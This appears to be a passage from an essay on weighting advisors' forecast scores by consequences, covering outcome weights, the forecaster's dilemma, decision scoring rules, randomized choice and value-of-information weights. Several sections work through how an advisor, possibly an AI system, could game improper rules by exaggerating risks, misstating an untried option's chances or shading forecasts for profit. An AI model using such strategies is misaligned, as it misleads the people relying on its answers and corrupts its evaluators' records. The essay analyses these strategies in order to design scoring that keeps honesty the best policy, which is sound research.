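The honest advisor scores best without weights and worst with them, behind even an advisor that announces a 90 percent chance of an event that happens one time in ten. The weighted scores are the same as the unweighted scores would be if the event happened 53 percent of the time.

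This can do damage even if the advisor isn't deliberately trying to exploit the weights. An operator that compares two versions of a model and releases the one with the lower weighted record will release the more alarmist one. If good outcomes carry the larger weight, the bias favors the less alarmist version.

### The forecaster's dilemma

In the extreme case, w₀ is zero and the scorer looks only at questions where the disaster happened. The best answer is then 1, whatever the evidence. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. The public looks at forecasts after a catastrophe, and if no one examines any others, forecasters do best by predicting calamity every time.

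They demonstrated the effect with simulated outcomes that had a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster knew part of what determined each outcome and made the best possible forecast from it. A second forecaster, the "extremist", had the same knowledge but always added 2.5 to the forecast. Over all 10,000 cases, the first forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. In the cases with the largest 5 percent of outcomes, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12. The same reversal occurred when the forecasters gave full probability distributions instead of single numbers.

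The reversal depends on how predictable the outcomes are. When the researchers made most of the variation predictable, the good forecaster scored better even on the extreme cases. The dilemma is therefore worst for events such as earthquakes and financial crises, which even the best forecasters can't predict well.

The formula for the best answer is the yes-or-no case of a general result. Lerch and colleagues credit Tilmann Gneiting and Roopesh Ranjan with showing in 2011 that a proper scoring rule stops being proper when the scorer multiplies it by a weight that varies with the outcome. To get the best expected score when forecasting an uncertain quantity such as rainfall, a forecaster would multiply the real probability of each outcome by that outcome's weight, then rescale the results to add up to one.

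### What a proper weighted rule can repair

The scorer can keep weights of this kind without rewarding exaggeration by applying them to the forecast as well as to the loss. Holzmann and Klar (2017) prove in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* that a rule weighted this way remains proper. In the example, the advisor answers 0.1, and the scorer converts this to 0.53 using the formula above and calculates the weighted Brier loss from 0.53. The advisor gains nothing by exaggerating, because the scorer has already made the adjustment that an exaggerating advisor would make.

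The repaired rule penalizes errors in small probabilities more heavily. With weights of 10 and 1, a slight error in a probability near zero raises the expected loss by as much as 100 times what it would under the plain Brier loss, while the same error near 0.9 raises it by about an eighth as much. Someone scoring forecasts of rare disasters may want this, since slight errors near zero barely change the plain Brier loss.

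But the conversion requires both weights, and the scorer only ever observes one. If the levee holds, nobody learns how much harm its failure would have done. The scorer has to estimate that harm, and so loses the main advantage of waiting for the outcome.

Gneiting and Ranjan proposed another fix for forecasts of quantities. A forecast of how high a river will rise implies a probability that it will stay below one metre, below two metres and so on. The scorer calculates a Brier loss for every level and gives the dangerous levels more weight. The scorer sets all the weights beforehand and counts every level, whether or not the river reaches it. In effect, this replaces one question whose weight depends on the outcome with many questions that have stake weights.

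Forecasts that consist of a single number caused more trouble. Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to emphasize extremes when scoring them. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, found one, after showing how easily forecasters can game the usual alternatives. In Taggart's example, a weather agency wants to know whether forecasting system B beats system A at predicting heavy rain, and it scores only certain hours:

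- If it scores the hours when at least 20 mm fell, B does best by forecasting as though heavy rain were certain.
- If it scores the hours when either system forecast at least 20 mm, B can forecast exactly 20 whenever that would probably beat A's forecast, and so bring the hour into the test.
- If it scores the hours when A forecast at least 20 mm, B has no way to cheat, but A can cap its forecasts at 19.9 and never face a comparison.

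Taggart's solution keeps every hour in the test and splits the squared error into two parts, one for amounts below 20 mm and one for amounts above. If a system forecasts 10 mm and 30 mm falls, the squared error is 400, of which 100 belongs to the upper part. If it forecasts 30 mm and 10 mm falls, 300 of the 400 belongs to the upper part. A false alarm therefore worsens the system's score for heavy rain, whereas a test restricted to hours of heavy rain would leave out the false alarm.

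It is less clear how much a scorer gains from proper weighted rules. In simulations by Lerch and colleagues, these rules were generally no better than unweighted ones at detecting which of two forecasts was superior, and sometimes much worse. Holzmann and Klar reply that the simulations missed the main use of weighted rules, which is to let someone who cares only about floods prefer a forecast that is good on floods but poor on ordinary days. That seems right, but an advisor that has answered questions about only two disasters has a short record on disasters under any rule.

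### Luck and hindsight

Outcome weights also make luck count for more. Suppose an honest advisor answers 0.1 to ten separate questions, each about an event with a 10 percent chance, and the weights are again 10 and 1. Its record depends on how many of the events happen:

| Events that happen | Chance of this | Plain record | Outcome-weighted record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 percent | 0.01 | 0.01 |
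| 1 | 39 percent | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 19 percent | 0.17 | 0.58 |

The advisor did the same thing in every row. Chance moves the plain record too, but by much less.

People make a similar mistake without any formula. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described decisions to students and varied only the outcome. In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life but kills 8 percent of patients. The students judged the decision more favourably when the man survived than when he died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. Most of those they asked agreed that the outcome should make no difference. In 2023, Aiyer and colleagues repeated the first experiment with nearly 700 participants, showing each person only one version of a decision, and found a larger effect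 than the original study had.

A bad outcome can be fair evidence against a decision if the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew. A surgeon whose patients keep dying may be ignoring warning signs that outsiders can't see. For a probability forecast, though, the loss already includes this evidence, so raising the question's weight after a bad outcome counts it twice.

The experiments also matter when a person judges how serious a question was or how far the advice was to blame. A labeller who knows that the patient died will probably find the stakes obvious and the advice careless. The simplest protection is to have the labeller judge the question before the outcome is known or, if it is already known, to hide it from the labeller.

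### Warnings that work

An advisor tells a town that its levee has a 70 percent chance of failing this season. The town reinforces the levee, and it holds. If the question was "Will the levee fail this season?", the warning has a loss of 0.49, while a rival advisor that answered 0.05 has a loss of 0.0025. The question also gets a low weight because there was no flood. If the town had ignored the warning and flooded, the same answer would have had a loss of 0.09 at ten times the weight. The advisor that gave the warning therefore gets the most credit when the town ignores it.

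Voters seem to have the same blind spot. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), compared American presidential election results with federal spending on disasters. Relief spending won votes for the president's party, but preparedness spending did not. They estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness reduced future damage by about 15 dollars. Voters might not have noticed the preparedness spending. A scorer could look for it, but would still miss the prevented disaster if they took the weight from realized harm, because there would be no harm to measure.

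Rewording the question as "Will the levee fail if the town leaves it as it is?" helps a little because it tests the warning fairly, but nobody can resolve that question once the town has reinforced the levee. The record then leaves out prevented disasters, and most of the remaining questions are ones where the warning changed nothing.

### The part the advice caused

Weighting by causal impact would give the levee warning proper credit, because it compares what happened with what would have happened without the advice. That baseline is hard to establish. Suppose two people describe the same chest pain and the advisor tells both to go to hospital. One was already about to drive there, so the advice made no difference. The other was going to bed, and the advice saved their life. The answers were identical and equally good, but their causal impacts were very different.

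The baseline also depends on what the advice replaced. Without the advisor, the second person might have called a nurse, searched the web or asked a different AI system. If these alternatives improve, the advisor's measured impact could shrink even if its answers stay the same.

A randomized experiment can measure the average impact of access to the advisor. If a thousand people with access suffer an average of 12 units of harm and a thousand similar people without it suffer 15, access prevented about 3 units per person. The scorer can use this result to judge whether the advisor is worth having, but not to weight each question, because the experiment doesn't show which answers prevented the harm.

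Causal impact would be a strange weight for accuracy even if we knew the baseline perfectly. Suppose 100 people each face an equally important yes-or-no decision and follow whatever the advisor tells them. Without the advisor, 90 would choose correctly. The advisor corrects 7 of the 10 who would have been wrong and misleads 3 of the 90 who would have been right. This raises the number of correct decisions from 90 to 94, so the advisor's error rate is 6 percent. But if we weight each answer by the change it caused, only the 10 changed decisions count. Since 3 of those changed for the worse, the error rate becomes 30 percent.

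An advisor that improved people's decisions can therefore look reckless on this measure. The weighting removes the 87 cases where the advisor rightly confirmed what people already thought and the 3 where it shared their error. The scorer could instead report the net gain, which here is four better decisions per hundred. That number is useful, but it measures the advisor's benefit and can't replace a record of its accuracy.

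### When the answer chooses the option

A different problem arises when the advisor predicts the result of each option and the asker picks the one that looks best, because only the chosen option's result is observed.

Suppose a patient is choosing between treatment A, which has a 60 percent chance of working, and treatment B, which has a 2 percent chance. If the advisor reports both chances honestly, the patient takes A and the advisor's expected Brier loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the advisor instead reports 0.01 for A and 0.02 for B, the patient takes B, which almost certainly fails, as predicted, and the expected loss falls to about 0.02. The false claim about A is never scored, because the patient doesn't try A. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) gives a similar example, in which an expert scored by Brier's rule does better by recommending a reliably bad option than a good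 one with uncertain results.

Measuring an advisor by its improvement on an earlier forecast leads to the same trouble. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert says so, the company invests in wind, and the expert earns nothing because it hasn't improved the wind forecast. If the expert also falsely claims that wind is hopeless, the company invests in solar, which the expert believes is the worse investment, and the expert gets credit for correcting the solar forecast.

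In *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm had identified the underlying problem. They proved that if the decision maker always takes the option that the forecasts favour, no scoring rule can give a single expert a strict reason to be honest about every option. But for a decision maker who picks the option with the highest reported chance of success, they found a rule that makes the expert honest about the chosen option. One version gives the expert a point if the option succeeds and subtracts the Brier loss. An honest forecast then scores p² on average, where p is the chance of success. That is 0.36 for treatment A and 0.0004 for treatment B, so the expert now scores higher when the patient takes A.

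The drawback is that the score no longer measures accuracy alone. An advisor whose patients have treatable illnesses will outscore an equally accurate one whose patients don't. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that something like this is unavoidable when the decision maker always follows the recommendation. Any rule that makes the advisor recommend the best option amounts to giving or selling the advisor a share in the result. Such a rule can also make the advisor report honestly how good the result will be on average, but not how probable a particular outcome is, such as a rare side effect.

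### Restoring honesty with a lottery

Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, worked out every scoring rule that keeps an expert honest when the forecast influences the choice. They show that if every option has some chance of being chosen, a rule exists that makes honesty about all of them strictly best. The later paper by Chen and colleagues gives the simplest such rule, which divides an ordinary proper score by the probability with which the decision maker chose the option.

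Suppose the patient's doctor commits to a lottery that selects the treatment with the better forecast 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent of the time. If the advisor is honest, A gets the 0.9 chance, and the expected score is

0.9 × (0.24 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.0196 / 0.1) = 0.2596

The probabilities cancel, so the advisor's expected score is the sum of its expected losses on both treatments, as if the doctor had tried each one. Now suppose the advisor again claims that A has a 1 percent chance. B gets the 0.9 chance, and A is tried only one time in ten. The expected loss on A rises from 0.24 to 0.24 + (0.6 − 0.01)² = 0.588, and the total becomes

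0.9 × (0.0196 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.588 / 0.1) = 0.608

The false claim has more than doubled the advisor's expected loss. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. If every question has some chance of being graded, and the questions less likely to be picked count for more when they are, students have no reason to neglect any.

There is some evidence that the method works on systems that learn from their scores. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated software agents that held private clues about the contents of two urns and took turns revising a shared forecast. A decision maker then chose an urn. When the choice was random and the scores were adjusted for the probability of that choice, the agents quickly learned to report accurately. When the decision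 maker always took the urn with the better forecast, manipulation appeared, although the decisions were often surprisingly good anyway. Choosing without a lottery may therefore do less harm in practice than the theory allows, but choosing between two urns is much simpler than making a medical decision.

Nobody would run this lottery for a grave decision. Of every 1,000 patients whom the advisor told the truth about, 100 would get treatment B, and about 58 of those would miss a recovery that A would have given them. The doctor could reduce the chance of the worse treatment to one in a thousand, but the scorer would then divide the loss by 0.001, and a single case could outweigh the rest of the record. The doctor also can't secretly ignore the lottery when it picks B, because the advisor is honest only as long as the lottery is real or the advisor believes it is. Doctors randomize in clinical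 trials, but normally when they don't know which treatment is better. The method is therefore most practical for decisions where a wrong choice does little harm, which are the ones that a consequence weight is supposed to count less.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests a way to avoid the lottery. The decision maker has a private signal about each option, and the experts forecast that signal instead of the final result. In the medical case, the advisor might predict what an independent specialist will conclude about each treatment. The specialist can assess both treatments, so the scorer can check both forecasts, and the patient can always have the better treatment. But the advisor's record then measures how well it predicts the specialist's conclusions, including the mistaken ones.

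### An advisor with an interest in the decision

So far, the decision has affected the advisor only through its score. An operator may also profit from the decision itself, for instance by earning a commission when the asker buys insurance.

Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) illustrates this case with a mayor who must hold a ceremony in either a park or a banquet hall. The mayor asks the local weather forecaster, who is related to the hall's owner, about the chance of rain. Suppose the mayor books the hall if the forecast is above 40 percent, the forecaster believes the chance is 30 percent, and the booking is worth 0.3 to the forecaster on the scale of the Brier loss. Saying 41 percent instead of 30 raises the forecaster's expected loss by only 0.012 and secures the booking.

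Boutilier's solution is a compensation rule, which sets the payment so that it and the expert's own gain from the decision add up to a proper score. Here the mayor could pay the forecaster according to the Brier loss and deduct 0.3 whenever the ceremony takes place in the hall. The deduction cancels the forecaster's gain from the booking, so an honest forecast is again the forecaster's best choice.

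To calculate the deduction, the mayor has to know what the booking is worth to the forecaster. If the mayor knows this only roughly, some incentive to misreport remains, and Boutilier derives limits on how large it can be. An operator has little reason to disclose its margins, so a scorer would often have to guess. Deducting from an operator's record also works only if the operator cares enough about the record for the deduction to offset its profit. The rule removes the conflict of interest but doesn't solve the problem of the untried option, because Boutilier assumes that the decision doesn't affect the event, which is true of rain but not of the outcome of a medical treatment.

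### Checking the stake labels against events

Realized harm is a poor weight, but it is the only available check on whether the stake labels were sound. We can check the labels this way without distorting the advisor's answers, as long as the results change only the labels of future questions.

Lerch and colleagues point out that grouping cases by forecast is sound, but grouping them by outcome leads back to the forecaster's dilemma. A stake label is a forecast of harm, so the checker should start with all the questions given a particular label and see what followed, rather than start with the disasters and look up their labels.

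Labels can be informative even when most of the serious harm follows questions labelled low-stakes. Suppose a labeller marks 100,000 questions as low-stakes and 1,000 as high-stakes, and serious harm follows 30 of the first group and 10 of the second. Serious harm is then about 33 times as common after a high label (1 percent) as after a low one (0.03 percent). Three quarters of the harm follows low labels only because the low group is a hundred times as large. A journalist who starts from the 40 cases of harm could therefore judge the labeller too harshly.

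The checker can use the same data to test the size of the weights. If stakes mean the extra harm from acting on a wrong answer, the checker should compare the harm that followed wrong and right answers within each label. Suppose the difference averages 2 units for questions labelled mild, 16 for moderate and 24 for severe. These are in the ratio 1 to 8 to 12, so weights of 1, 8 and 24 would give severe questions twice the weight these events support. The estimate is rough because wrong answers may be more common among patients who were already sicker.

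Prevented harm can distort this check as well. If people take extra care with questions that look grave, questions correctly labeled severe may be followed by little harm. A checker who ignored those precautions would lower the weight on the questions where they were working. Checkers can reduce this error by recording what each person did after receiving the answer and comparing people who took similar precautions.

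## Weighting by how much an answer could improve the decision

Even when the stakes and the realized harm are both large, an answer may make no difference, because the person would have done the same thing without it. The value of information counts only the expected improvement in the decision. If the answer is sure to be true, this is the value of perfect information:

value of perfect information = expected payoff of choosing after learning the truth − expected payoff of the best choice now

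It is never negative, because someone who learns the truth can still make the choice they would have made anyway.

### A large loss with a small value

In question A, a warehouse owner asks whether the warehouse will flood this year. The chance is 0.001, a flood would cost 1,000,000 units, and barriers that prevent the loss cost 100. In question B, a farmer asks whether frost will destroy a crop worth 10,000. The chance is 0.5, and protecting the crop costs 5,000.

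Without barriers, the warehouse owner faces an expected loss of 1,000, so the best choice now is to pay 100 for them. An owner who knew whether a flood was coming would buy barriers only if it was, at an average cost of 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. The value of perfect information is therefore 100 − 0.1 = 99.9. The owner avoids the million-unit loss with or without an answer, so the answer can save only the price of the barriers in a year without a flood.

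The farmer expects to lose 5,000 whether or not they protect the crop. If they knew the truth, they would pay 5,000 only half the time, or 2,500 on average, so knowing it is worth 2,500. The worst loss in question A is a hundred times that in question B, but knowing the answer to A is worth only about a twenty-fifth as much.

In decisions like these, a quick way to find the value of perfect information is to take the smaller of two expected costs, that of protecting needlessly and that of going unprotected when the event comes. For the warehouse, these are 0.999 × 100 = 99.9 and 0.001 × 999,900 = 999.9. A sensible owner deciding without an answer accepts the smaller cost, and a true answer removes it. The larger cost is the extra harm the owner would suffer by following a false answer instead of choosing unaided. The two costs add up to the wrong-answer loss, which was the most suitable reading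 of stakes.

| Question | Worst loss | Value of a true answer | Harm from following a false answer | Wrong-answer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (flood) | 1,000,000 | 99.9 | 999.9 | 1,099.8 |
| B (frost) | 10,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 5,000 |

### Answers that may be wrong

No advisor is always right, so an advisor's answers are usually worth less than answers that were certain to be correct. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a piece of information as the largest reduction in expected loss that someone could achieve by using it.

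Suppose the advisor says only yes or no, and is right equally often whether or not the event is coming. Its answers would then have these values:

| How often the advisor is right | Value for question A | Value for question B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 0 | 500 |
| 80 percent | 0 | 1,500 |
| 95 percent | 44.9 | 2,250 |
| 99 percent | 88.9 | 2,450 |
| Always | 99.9 | 2,500 |

An advisor that is right 80 percent of the time is useful to the farmer but not to the warehouse owner. If its answer is that there will be no flood, the chance of one falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,000. The expected loss without barriers is still 250, so the owner should buy them whatever the answer is. A "no" can change that decision only if the advisor is right more than about 91 percent of the time.

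### Questions that would change a forecaster's mind

The value of information can also help people choose which questions to ask. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested this for the Forecasting Research Institute. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk, along with three superforecasters (generalists with exceptional records of accurate prediction). Each person estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would change the estimate. The researchers turned these events into 75 forecasting questions.

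Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, then about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. They estimated the probability of a "yes" and the probability of extinction given a "yes". From these estimates, McCaslin and colleagues calculated how much knowing the answer would reduce a forecaster's expected log loss on the extinction question. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. They divided this reduction by the reduction expected from learning for certain whether extinction would happen, and called the result the percentage of maximum value of information.

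One question was whether AI systems would, by 2030, be preventing large numbers of people from voting, moving freely or using their money. One superforecaster gave this a 0.5 percent chance and said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1 to 10 percent. For these estimates to be consistent, the risk would have to fall to about 0.05 percent if it didn't happen. Learning the answer would therefore reduce this person's expected log loss by about 0.0020, which is 25 percent of the maximum possible reduction of 0.0079. The average across all eight people was 3.55 percent, most of it due to this one person.

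Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting platforms (p = 0.025). Among questions resolving later, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison somewhat favours the interview questions because most of them had passed a screening for informativeness, much of it by the same eight people, while the researchers chose the platform questions mainly for popularity.

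McCaslin and colleagues also surveyed 11 experts who were much more worried about extinction than the superforecasters, though only four to six of them rated each question. The experts' highest-scoring question was whether the world would still have no AI system by 2070 that was both highly capable and aligned, meaning that it reliably does what people intend. It scored 14.71 percent with the experts and 0.37 percent with the superforecasters, who on average found a "yes" slightly reassuring. They may have thought it would mean that nobody had built a highly capable system. The researchers call this weak evidence that the two groups value different questions. The groups differed in both training and opinion, so the study can't show which mattered.

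The ratings may also depend heavily on wording. The experts would become more worried if AI systems took away people's freedoms, but a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that such a shock might push governments to reduce the risk. The institute replied that the sample was very small, and that in another of its studies an overlapping group would have become less worried after incidents involving deaths or damage.

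The percentage measures a change in belief, not in payoff. A perfectly reliable answer would score 100 percent on both the flood question and the frost question, although it would be worth 99.9 units to the warehouse owner and 2,500 to the farmer. It would also score 100 percent on a prognosis that neither patient nor doctor could act on. An answer that greatly changed estimates of extinction risk might not change any government's policy.

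### The decisions inside a scoring rule

Changes in belief and in payoff are still related, because an improvement in log loss is also an average improvement in payoff over a particular mixture of decisions. The same is true of Brier loss, with a different mixture. Levinstein (2017) explains this in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, using a theorem that M. J. Schervish published in 1989.

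Suppose a person takes precautions if the chance of an event is above a threshold c. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that a rational person's threshold depends on the ratio of the loss from a false alarm to the loss from a missed event, which is c/(1 − c). We can therefore set the first loss at c and the second at 1 − c. The warehouse owner's threshold is 0.0001 and the farmer's is 0.5.

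Now suppose a scorer doesn't know the threshold and treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The advisor answers q. If the event doesn't happen, everyone with a threshold below q has taken precautions needlessly. If it does happen, everyone with a threshold above q has failed to take them. The average costs are

event doesn't happen: ∫₀^q c dc = q²/2

event happens: ∫_q^1 (1 − c) dc = (1 − q)²/2

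These average losses are half the Brier loss, as *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) also finds. For example, if the advisor answers 0.9 and the event doesn't happen, 90 percent of people act needlessly and lose 0.45 on average. The average loss over everyone is 0.405, half the Brier loss of 0.81. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) states this result without the factor of one half, but that doesn't affect how advisors rank.

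The same calculation gives log loss if each threshold c has weight 1/(c(1 − c)). The weight is 4 at a threshold of 0.5 and about 101 at 0.01, so a decision with a 1 percent threshold counts about 25 times as much as one with a 50 percent threshold. In Levinstein's account, the weight on a threshold represents the chance of facing a decision at that threshold multiplied by the decision's stakes. Every proper scoring rule therefore contains consequence weights, even if the scorer never chose any.

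Simple accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no calls, puts all the weight on a single threshold, usually one half. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) compares formulas for combining two probabilities. Given 0.3 and 0.8, one formula returns 0.55 and another 0.86. Both are above one half, so they get the same accuracy score, but someone with a threshold of 0.7 would take precautions only after hearing the second.

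These hidden weights can change which information seems more valuable. In an example from Levinstein, a sports fan gives their team an even chance of winning and can make one of two enquiries. The first would reveal who is pitching and move the estimate to either 75 or 25 percent. The second has a 20 percent chance of revealing the winner and otherwise reveals nothing. The expected Brier loss is lower for the first enquiry (0.1875 against 0.2), but the expected log loss is lower for the second (about 0.55 against 0.56). Someone who would act at any chance above 10 percent gains nothing from learning the pitcher's name, because they would act at both 25 and 75 percent. Log loss gives more weight than Brier loss does to people with thresholds this low.

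The choice can also change which model a hospital would pick. Flores and colleagues compared four breast cancer prediction models that doctors can use to decide who should take the preventive drug tamoxifen. Recommended risk thresholds for treatment range from 1.66 to 3 percent. One model, which the researchers had tuned to a threshold of 2 percent, had the worst ordinary Brier loss, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. When the researchers averaged the loss over only the recommended thresholds, that model had the best score, 0.000545 against 0.000662. The ordinary loss had penalized it for errors at thresholds that no doctor would use.

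A scorer who knows roughly which decisions people face can build that knowledge into the scoring rule. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which concerns AI agents that report their own chance of success, uses a family of rules in which two parameters set the curve of weights across decision thresholds. Under every rule in the family, an agent gets its best expected score by reporting its honest estimate. Flores and colleagues object to a similar use of such curves because practitioners can't easily justify the parameters, and they prefer to specify a simple range.

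Weighting the whole question by its consequences is a poor substitute for choosing the right thresholds. Suppose the real chance of a flood is 0.001 and the advisor says 0.00005. The warehouse owner then skips the barriers, which raises their expected loss by 900 units. The advisor's expected Brier loss rises by less than a millionth, and its expected log loss by about 0.002. A huge consequence weight would make the increase in Brier loss noticeable, but it would also magnify the random variation in the score, which depends on whether the flood happens, by the same factor.

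### Whose beliefs and options

The value of information depends on who is deciding. If the farmer has seen signs of frost and thinks it 90 percent likely, the value of a perfect answer to question B falls from 2,500 to 500. If the odds are unchanged but protecting the crop costs 50 units instead of 5,000, the value falls to 25. A farmer who cannot afford any protection has no decision to improve, so the value is zero, even though the frost may ruin them.

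Scorers can deal with most of this by defining a standard asker, who takes the general rate of the event as its probability and has the options that people in that situation usually have. This requires the same inputs as the wrong-answer loss, but the result is more sensitive to the probability. When the chance of frost rises from 50 to 90 percent, the wrong-answer loss stays at 5,000 while the value of information falls by four fifths. The standard asker also doesn't represent people who have fewer options than usual, so a separate standard is worth setting for them where the difference is large.

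If the payoffs are unclear, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, suggest testing the value of information under every possible proper scoring rule. Some comparisons come out the same under every rule. For example, a well-run poll of 5,000 voters is worth more than one of 50 for any decision about the election. But the test only compares sources of information about the same event, so it can't show whether a question about frost should count more than one about a flood.

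### People who already have good help

Suppose the farmer's neighbour predicts frost correctly 95 percent of the time. The neighbour's forecast is worth 2,250, so even a perfect answer from the advisor adds only 250. Amin and colleagues call this added value the marginal value of the advisor's information. Like causal impact, it depends on what other help the person has. If the scorer uses marginal value as the weight, a mistake counts ten times as much for a farmer without such a neighbour.

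This is the right result for someone deciding whether to pay for the advisor. Guo and colleagues measure a similar quantity, the information an AI prediction could add to what people's own decisions already reflect. In their experiment, a model that offered more of this information improved people's decisions more. For a record of accuracy, which has a different purpose, the scorer can keep other people's help out of the weight by calculating the answer's value to someone without such help.

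Doing this is also practical because other help doesn't always make an answer less valuable. An advisor that is right 80 percent of the time is worthless to the warehouse owner when used alone. But if two such advisors make independent errors and both predict no flood, the chance of a flood falls below the owner's threshold. The two are worth about 24 units together.

If the second advisor only repeats the first one's source, their agreement adds no information. An owner who mistakes it for independent evidence will skip the barriers too often and lose about 120 units more on average than by ignoring both advisors. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect, and show that it can make people's decisions worse even when the AI's information is good. To weight a question by marginal value, a labeller would therefore need to know what other help the person had, where it came from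 and whether the person understood the overlap.

### Questions that seem settled

Someone asks whether two cleaning products are safe to mix. There is a 99.99 percent chance that the mixture gives off a poisonous gas. Mixing them would then cause 1,000 units of harm, while keeping them apart needlessly would cause 1 unit. Anyone who knows this will keep them apart, so a perfect answer is worth only 0.0001 × 1 = 0.0001 units. If the advisor confidently says the mixture is safe and the person believes it, the expected harm is about 1,000 units, yet the mistake would hardly affect the advisor's record if answers were weighted by value of information.

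If the scorer knows nothing about the decision and treats all thresholds as equally likely, the average value of a perfect answer is p(1 − p)/2, where p is the chance of the event. This value is highest when p is 1/2 and approaches zero as the event becomes certain either way. The weights are therefore generally higher for questions on which even a faultless advisor has a high expected Brier loss.

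A defender of the measure could reply that people who ask about cleaning products may not know the danger. If someone is about to mix them, a true answer prevents nearly 1,000 units of harm. The labeller should therefore base the value on what the person would do without an answer, but judge the results by the best available evidence. I think this reply is right for that person, but it doesn't cover someone who knew the danger, asked only to make sure and then trusted a false answer.

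A false answer can harm someone who would otherwise have chosen well, so the scorer has to add that harm to the value of information. For that person, the sum is the loss from a wrong answer. The value of information is therefore better suited to choosing which questions to ask than to deciding how much an error should count.

### When the weight depends on the advisor

Weighting by the value of an imperfect answer is circular, because calculating that value requires the advisor's reliability, which the record is supposed to measure. It can also reward bad advisors. For the flood question, the weight would be 88.9 for an advisor that is right 99 percent of the time and zero for one that is right 80 percent of the time, so the weaker advisor's mistakes about floods would not count against it.

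Levinstein gives an extreme example of how an advisor's accuracy can differ from its value. Bob is certain that every false claim is true and every true claim is false. A user who takes his answers at face value will be wrong every time. But someone who knows this about Bob can learn the truth by believing the opposite of what he says, so for them, asking Bob is as valuable as asking a perfect advisor.

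The value of perfect information avoids the circularity because it depends only on the probability of the event and the payoffs, so a question gets the same weight for every advisor. This overstates how much a weak advisor could help. The warehouse owner, for example, gains nothing from an advisor that is right 80 percent of the time. A scorer who wants a more realistic figure can choose one level of reliability in advance, perhaps from the results of earlier advisors, and use it for every advisor. But if that level is 80 percent, the flood question gets zero weight even for an advisor reliable enough to help.

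## The three measures applied to the same record

Suppose three advisors, X, Y and Z, answer the same three questions. The people who asked never see the answers and base their decisions only on how often such events happen.

A hospital pharmacist asks whether a suspect batch of a drug will fail its sterility test, as one suspect batch in five does. Using a contaminated batch would cause 499 units more harm than holding it back, while holding back a sterile one would cause 0.25 units of harm. The pharmacist holds the batch back and it fails the test. The supplier replaces it for free, and nobody is harmed.

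The organizers of a village fair ask whether it will rain. The chance of rain is 50 percent. A tent costs 10 units, and rain without a tent would cost them 20. They hire the tent and the day stays dry, so they have spent 10 units on a tent they didn't need.

A tenant asks whether a smoke alarm due on Friday will arrive late. The chance is 4 percent. Waiting for a late alarm and buying an unneeded spare would each do 1 unit of harm on average. The tenant waits. The alarm comes on time, but a fire on Thursday night does 90 units of harm.

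With stakes measured by the wrong-answer loss, these questions have stakes of 100, 10 and 1. A true answer would be worth 0.2, 5 and 0.04, and the harm that followed was 0, 10 and 90. Only the ratios within a column matter, so the table multiplies the values of information by five and halves the harms:

| Question | Stakes | Value of information | Realized impact | X's loss | Y's loss | Z's loss |
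|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug batch | 100 | 1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Village fair | 10 | 25 | 5 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Smoke alarm | 1 | 0.2 | 45 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

By stakes, X's record is (100 × 0.04 + 10 × 0.36 + 1 × 0.09) / 111, or 0.069. The other records follow in the same way:

| Weight | X | Y | Z | Effective number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.163 | 0.260 | 0.140 | 3 |
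| Stakes | 0.069 | 0.233 | 0.167 | 1.2 |
| Value of information | 0.346 | 0.051 | 0.245 | 1.1 |
| Realized impact | 0.117 | 0.445 | 0.034 | 1.2 |

X is best by stakes, Y by value of information and Z by realized impact. Under each measure, one question has at least 90 percent of the weight, so three answers are very little evidence of which advisor is better.

The smoke alarm also shows that weighting answers by the size of the event can give odd results. Y wrongly gave a 70 percent chance of a late delivery, and that answer gets the heaviest penalty under realized impact. But it was the only answer that could have limited the damage, because a tenant who believed Y would have bought an alarm from a shop and might have had it working on Thursday night.

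### What each weight demands

| | Stakes | Value of information | Realized impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the scorer knows the weight | Before the answer | Before the answer | After the outcome |
| What the labeller must know | The chance of the event and the harm of each mistake | The same, and what the person would do without an answer | What happened and, for causal impact, what would have happened without the advice |
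| Whether honesty remains the best policy | Yes | Yes, if the weight doesn't depend on the answer | No, unless the scorer also adjusts the forecast |
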